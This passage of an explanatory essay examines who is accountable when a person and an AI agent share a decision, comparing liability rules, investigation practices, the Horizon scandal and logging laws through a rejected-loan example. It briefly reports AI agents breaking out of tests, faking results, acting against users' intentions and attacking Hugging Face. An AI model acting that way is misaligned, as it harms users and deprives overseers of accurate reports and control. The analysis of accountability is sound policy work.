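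Under such an arrangement, a company could avoid compensating anyone by describing every failure as a lesson and publishing a list of improvements. Separation also doesn't reliably protect the people who need it most. After the Tempe crash, safety investigators criticised several parties, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

OpenAI's response partly supports the objection. OpenAI reports that it hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. In American lawsuits, companies can often keep such work confidential. OpenAI did let independent researchers in, though it did not have to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But they spent only six days there, and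 Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13.

That limit excludes most of the events in the table above. The researchers could study what the agents did during the attack, but the missed warnings in May, on June 27 and on July 5 fell outside the period. An investigation with these terms can explain the agents' behaviour well but reveal little about whether managers had a fair chance to stop them. Readers who don't notice the dates may mistake it for an independent investigation of the whole incident.

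The objection is mainly to protecting the wrong material. American aviation law protects the safety board's conclusions, but courts can still use factual evidence such as measurements from the wreckage. A similar division would work for AI incidents. Engineers could speak to safety investigators without their statements becoming evidence against them, while courts and regulators could still obtain logs, permissions, instructions and earlier warnings. A company could not make a record confidential by giving it to the safety team. Staff would still need protection from their employer, so the attorneys general's demand about whistleblowers belongs in the same letter as their demand for records.

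Some conflicts would remain. An engineer's statement may be the only evidence that a manager ignored a warning, and keeping it secret would deprive a victim of that evidence. This loss is easier to justify if the investigators are independent and publish their findings. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If the developer chooses the dates, experts and records, it gets the benefits of a separate safety investigation but gives the public little in return.

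## Accountability rules for cases that stay unclear

Some investigations can't establish whether a human or an AI made a decision, even when everyone cooperates. If a loan officer and her bank's AI agent shared an account and the bank kept no other records, nobody may ever learn which of them sent an unlawful rejection letter. The applicant has still lost money, so someone has to decide who is accountable for the letter without knowing who sent it.

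Four main kinds of rule cover cases that stay unclear. A company can name one person as responsible for each decision. The law can make the deployer answer for its AI as it would for an employee, make the producer pay for harm caused by a defective system even without proof of carelessness, or divide fault among the parties according to their conduct.

### Naming one person for each decision

When a person is named in advance, a harmed customer has someone to ask, and that person knows to check the decision before anything goes wrong. The rule also works without an investigation. If the bank had put the loan officer in charge of every letter from the shared account, she would answer for this one whether or not she sent it. The main objection is that she might be held responsible for a letter she had no way of stopping.

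In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) polled a panel of AI experts. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72% of the 29 who responded agreed that governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talking as if agents "decide" makes it easier for firms and governments to disguise their own responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it held only for high-stakes decisions.

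The article about the panel recommended both naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than governing a system well. A company could quickly do the first and never do the second. The experts voted only on whether to treat agents as autonomous, so their vote doesn't settle which recommendation matters more or whether naming a single employee is a mistake.

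The behavioural evidence mostly supports the objection. People gave an employee more of the responsibility when her teammate was an AI, and they blamed drivers for crashes they could hardly have avoided. A name on a form would make it even easier to blame the nearest person and look no further. Naming someone may not make them careful either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that AI weakens users' sense of responsibility for the decisions it helps them make, and the drone overseers with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. But none of these researchers tested what happens when a company names someone beforehand, which might counteract the effect.

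According to a report from BSI, the British standards body, a person's or team's title matters less than whether they have real power and resources. The loan officer would need to see each letter before it goes out, have time to read it and be free to stop it. If the bank can't arrange this, it should instead name the manager who set up the account.

Lawmakers can hold the party in control responsible instead of the nearest person, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does. While an approved self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat commits no offence for how the car drives. The company that obtained the approval answers to the regulator for the driving. The person still has other duties, such as insuring the car, and must be ready to respond if the car signals them to take over. Their legal protection ends when a warning period runs out, so the handover problem that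 Elish described could return, though the person would at least have been warned.

The Act would not have protected the safety driver in the Tempe crash, because it applies only to cars that can drive without a person monitoring them. Its protection also depends on a record of whether the feature was on. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

### Treating the AI like an employee

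In many countries, an employer has to pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause at work, even if the employer itself was careful. If this rule also covered AI, the victim would not need to find out whether a human or an AI made the decision. The bank would pay whether the loan officer or the AI agent sent the letter, because both work for it. The bank also chose the agent, gave it access to the account and profits from its work.

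A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal didn't need to compare the chatbot to an employee, because it held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

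California has since barred a broader version of the airline's argument. The governor signed AB 316 in October 2025, according to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the new section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, so the law is mainly a precaution.

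Business groups objected that an early version of the California bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence defendants could still use. The final text lets them argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity.

This makes AB 316 much narrower than an employer rule. The applicant still has to prove her case, and the bank can argue that nobody could have foreseen the letter or that the vendor was at fault. The law also covers anyone who "used" the AI, which might include the loan officer. The officer could presumably still argue that she didn't send the letter, since that concerns causation, but the shared account would make this hard to show.

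The main objection to a full employer rule is that an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrongful, and it is unclear what counts as wrongful for software. Courts could ask whether the same act would have been wrongful if an employee had done it. This test works for an unlawful rejection letter, but less well for a task no employee could do, such as reviewing a million accounts in an hour.

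Lasser-Chere and colleagues add that background checks and progressive discipline transfer poorly to AI agents. They argue that an agent's good record is useful evidence of how it behaves in familiar conditions, but doesn't reveal a character that will hold up in new ones. This is a good reason not to manage an agent like a member of staff, but a weaker reason to excuse the bank from paying, because the bank can restrict the agent's permissions, test it or switch it off.

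Comparing AI agents to employees can do harm inside a company, though. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented an AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. The accountability they assigned to individuals for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8. A law can hold companies liable for an agent as if it were an employee without encouraging anyone to call it one.

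Jurors may also need to be told explicitly that the agent's share of the blame belongs to the bank. In the mock trials by Nguyen and colleagues, many people who had blamed the AI did not pass all of that blame to the company once they had to leave the AI out. Jurors may still be willing to hold the bank answerable, since the same researchers cite work by Hans in which actual jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

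An employer rule also barely covers private operators such as the person behind MJ Rathbun. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from Harvard that would cover them by treating AI somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs. The proposal classes low-risk systems with a clear owner as Pomeranians and dangerous ones with an owner as pit bulls, which need closer regulation. Harmless systems that nobody controls are foxes, which people mostly tolerate, and dangerous ones are wolves. Farrar gives the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but investigators traced those agents to OpenAI within days. An agent that seems to have no owner may have one who hasn't been found yet.

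### Making the producer liable without fault

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, a producer has to pay for certain kinds of harm caused by its defective product, even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it online.

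Its preamble calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. A victim doesn't have to find the engineer who made a mistake, and the producer can spread the cost across its customers. The preamble also addresses Matthias's worry about learning machines, because a manufacturer that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. However, the producer need not pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

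Victims do still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive helps them when the facts are unclear:

- If a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If a product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
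- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. It can't reduce what it owes by showing that someone else contributed to the harm, such as a careless employee at the company using the product, but a court may reduce the amount if the victim was also at fault.

These rules would not help the rejected applicant. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about shopping and banking agents, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. People harmed in these ways have to rely on other laws.

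The directive would also not cover some of the best-known agent incidents. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. It also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business, and producers that never put their product on the market or into service. The second exemption matters for research prototypes like the one OpenAI was testing.

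After a correction in May 2026, the directive applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026, but countries must also write it into national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) told German-speaking readers that the new rules would cover apps and lost data from December 9. However, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament. Austrian victims may therefore have to wait for rights that people in a neighbouring country already have.

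The main political objection is that Europe already has enough rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument against more safety duties, but the AI Act relies mainly on duties and fines and doesn't create a general right to compensation. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent agent incidents have drawn attention to harm before a product goes on sale.

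A more practical objection is that the producer may have little control over how a bank uses its agent. If the producer pays for everything, the bank has less reason to supervise the agent.

Evidence on blame gives the rule some support. When a human and a machine both made a driving mistake, people blamed the machine less, and in one study that result included ratings of the carmaker. Producer liability would matter most in such cases, because it doesn't depend on how strongly anyone disapproves of the producer. It may also match what people expect. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey by Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm from machines but expected developers to pay more.

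### Dividing fault by conduct

In 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that, unlike the European directive, deals directly with discrimination. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, section 6-1-1707 applies to lawsuits under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Courts decide what share of the fault belongs to the developers and what share to the deployers.

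Such a rule is attractive because each party pays for what it did. A vendor that never tested its model for discrimination pays more than one that tested it thoroughly, and a bank that ignored the vendor's warnings pays more than one that followed them. The rule also fits the finding that people care a great deal about conduct when one party has clearly behaved worse.

The rule depends on the information that is missing in an unclear case. People may fill the gap with assumptions about humans and machines, and the experiments suggest that they often blame the human more when neither party clearly acted worse. Mock jurors were also better at ranking parties by fault than at measuring how much fault each had. On a $20,000 loss, an error of ten percentage points changes a party's share by $2,000.

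The victim can also lose out if one of the parties can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that the victim could collect the full damages from any one of them. But a court would still have to find that someone had been careless.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts can also resolve doubt in favour of the machine. The British Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in its branches. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, but it raised the same question of whether a person or a computer had caused a loss. From 1999, it sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for crimes such as theft and false accounting, and some went to prison.

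Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Subpostmasters had difficulty producing such evidence because Fujitsu, which supplied the Post Office's accounting system, kept the records of known errors. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, so an entry in those accounts did not by itself show who had made it.

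The presumption is based on how often software works, which is different from how likely it is to be right when it reports a shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 300 daily accounts a year, and the software reports a false shortfall in one account out of 100,000. It is right 99.999% of the time but still reports 30 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts cause another 30, half of the people under suspicion are innocent.

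In 2019, the High Court found that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. Reform of the evidence rule has been slower. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing it. One difficulty is deciding what a new rule should cover, because prosecutors use routine computer evidence such as text messages every day.

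A similar presumption would be even harder to defend for AI agents, which can make bad decisions without malfunctioning. If a court presumed that the bank's agent had worked properly, the loan officer would become the likely culprit by default. The European directive does the opposite by presuming a defect when a company withholds evidence. This is fairer because the company usually has the records and can rebut the presumption by producing them.

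### What companies have to record and report

Presumptions matter less if good records exist. Several new laws require AI companies to keep logs or report incidents, but mainly to address other problems.

| Law | Main duty | Human and AI contributions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must log events; providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | No general duty to separate them |
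| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | A short description of the incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No specific duty to separate them |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of who made a decision. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must also record who checked the result. If that requirement also applied to lending, the bank could have established much more easily whether a person had checked the rejection.

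The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role. This explanation would help the applicant more than an incident report to a regulator, but only if the bank knows what the AI's role was. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2, 2028.

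SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both deal with severe harms from the most advanced models, so neither would require a report on a rejected loan. Even for an incident they cover, a developer could describe it without saying which steps a person approved.

None of the three laws therefore contains a general requirement to report what the human and the AI each did. Regulators could fix this by asking who or what started the action, whether a person approved it, how long that person had, and whether they could have refused. Factual questions like these would be more useful than asking for the cause, because a company can choose an accurate label that favours it, as Amazon's dispute over Kiro showed. American crash reporting is a partial model because it already covers whether a car's automated system was on shortly before impact.

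### One rejected loan under each rule

The four rules are easiest to compare in a single case. Suppose the unlawful letter forced the applicant to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, which cost her $20,000. The bank bought its agent from a vendor. The evidence suggests a 50% chance that the agent sent the letter and a 50% chance that the loan officer did.

Suppose that if the agent sent it, a court would put 60% of the fault on the vendor for poor testing and 40% on the bank for poor supervision. If the officer sent it, the bank would bear all the fault because it answers for its staff. If both possibilities are equally likely, weighting the shares by probability gives the vendor 30% and the bank 70%. Courts don't necessarily calculate shares this way, but it is a simple, even-handed way to account for the doubt.

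| Rule | Who pays the applicant | Who has reason to keep good records |
|---|---|---|
| Named person, with the officer personally liable | The officer, as far as she can afford it | The officer, though the bank controls the logs |
| Deployer answers as an employer | The bank pays $20,000 | The bank, if it hopes to recover money from the vendor |
| Producer liability under the current EU directive | Nobody, because it doesn't cover this loss | Nobody, as far as this rule is concerned |
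| Producer liability extended to discrimination | The vendor pays $20,000 if a defect in the agent probably caused the rejection, otherwise nothing | The vendor, though the bank controls the logs |
| Fault divided by conduct | The bank pays $14,000 and the vendor $6,000 | Whichever company expects the records to help it |

The employer rule is best for the applicant because she gets her money without showing who sent the letter. Extending producer liability to discrimination would help her less than it seems, because she would first need evidence that the agent was involved at all. If the probability that it was involved were exactly 50%, she might get nothing. She might also struggle to get the bank's logs if she sued only the vendor.

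Dividing fault by conduct gives the companies little reason to keep records. Without logs, the bank pays $14,000. With logs, it pays $20,000 if they show that the officer sent the letter and $8,000 if they show that the agent did. The average is still $14,000, so the bank would spend money on logging and gain nothing. Once it has seen logs that identify the officer, it would save $6,000 by getting rid of them.

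A presumption against whoever should have kept the records would change this. If the bank had to pay the full $20,000 whenever its logs were missing, keeping them would save it $6,000 on average. It would also gain nothing by destroying logs that showed it was at fault, because it would pay $20,000 either way. The presumption should apply only to records that a company could reasonably have kept, or it would punish small firms for failing to predict what a court might want.

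Lawmakers can also combine the rules. The bank could pay the applicant in full, as an employer would, and then recover part of the money from the vendor based on how each company acted. The applicant would not have to wait while the two companies argued about the logs, and both companies would still have a reason to prevent the next unlawful letter. The bank would pay more if the vendor went bankrupt, but the bank, unlike the applicant, chose the vendor.

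The loan officer would owe nothing under this arrangement, but she could still lose her job. A bank that has just paid $20,000 may want to show that it has dealt with the problem, and she is the only person named on the account. She would need the logs to defend herself as much as the applicant needs them to sue, so any duty to disclose them should also cover an employee the company blames.
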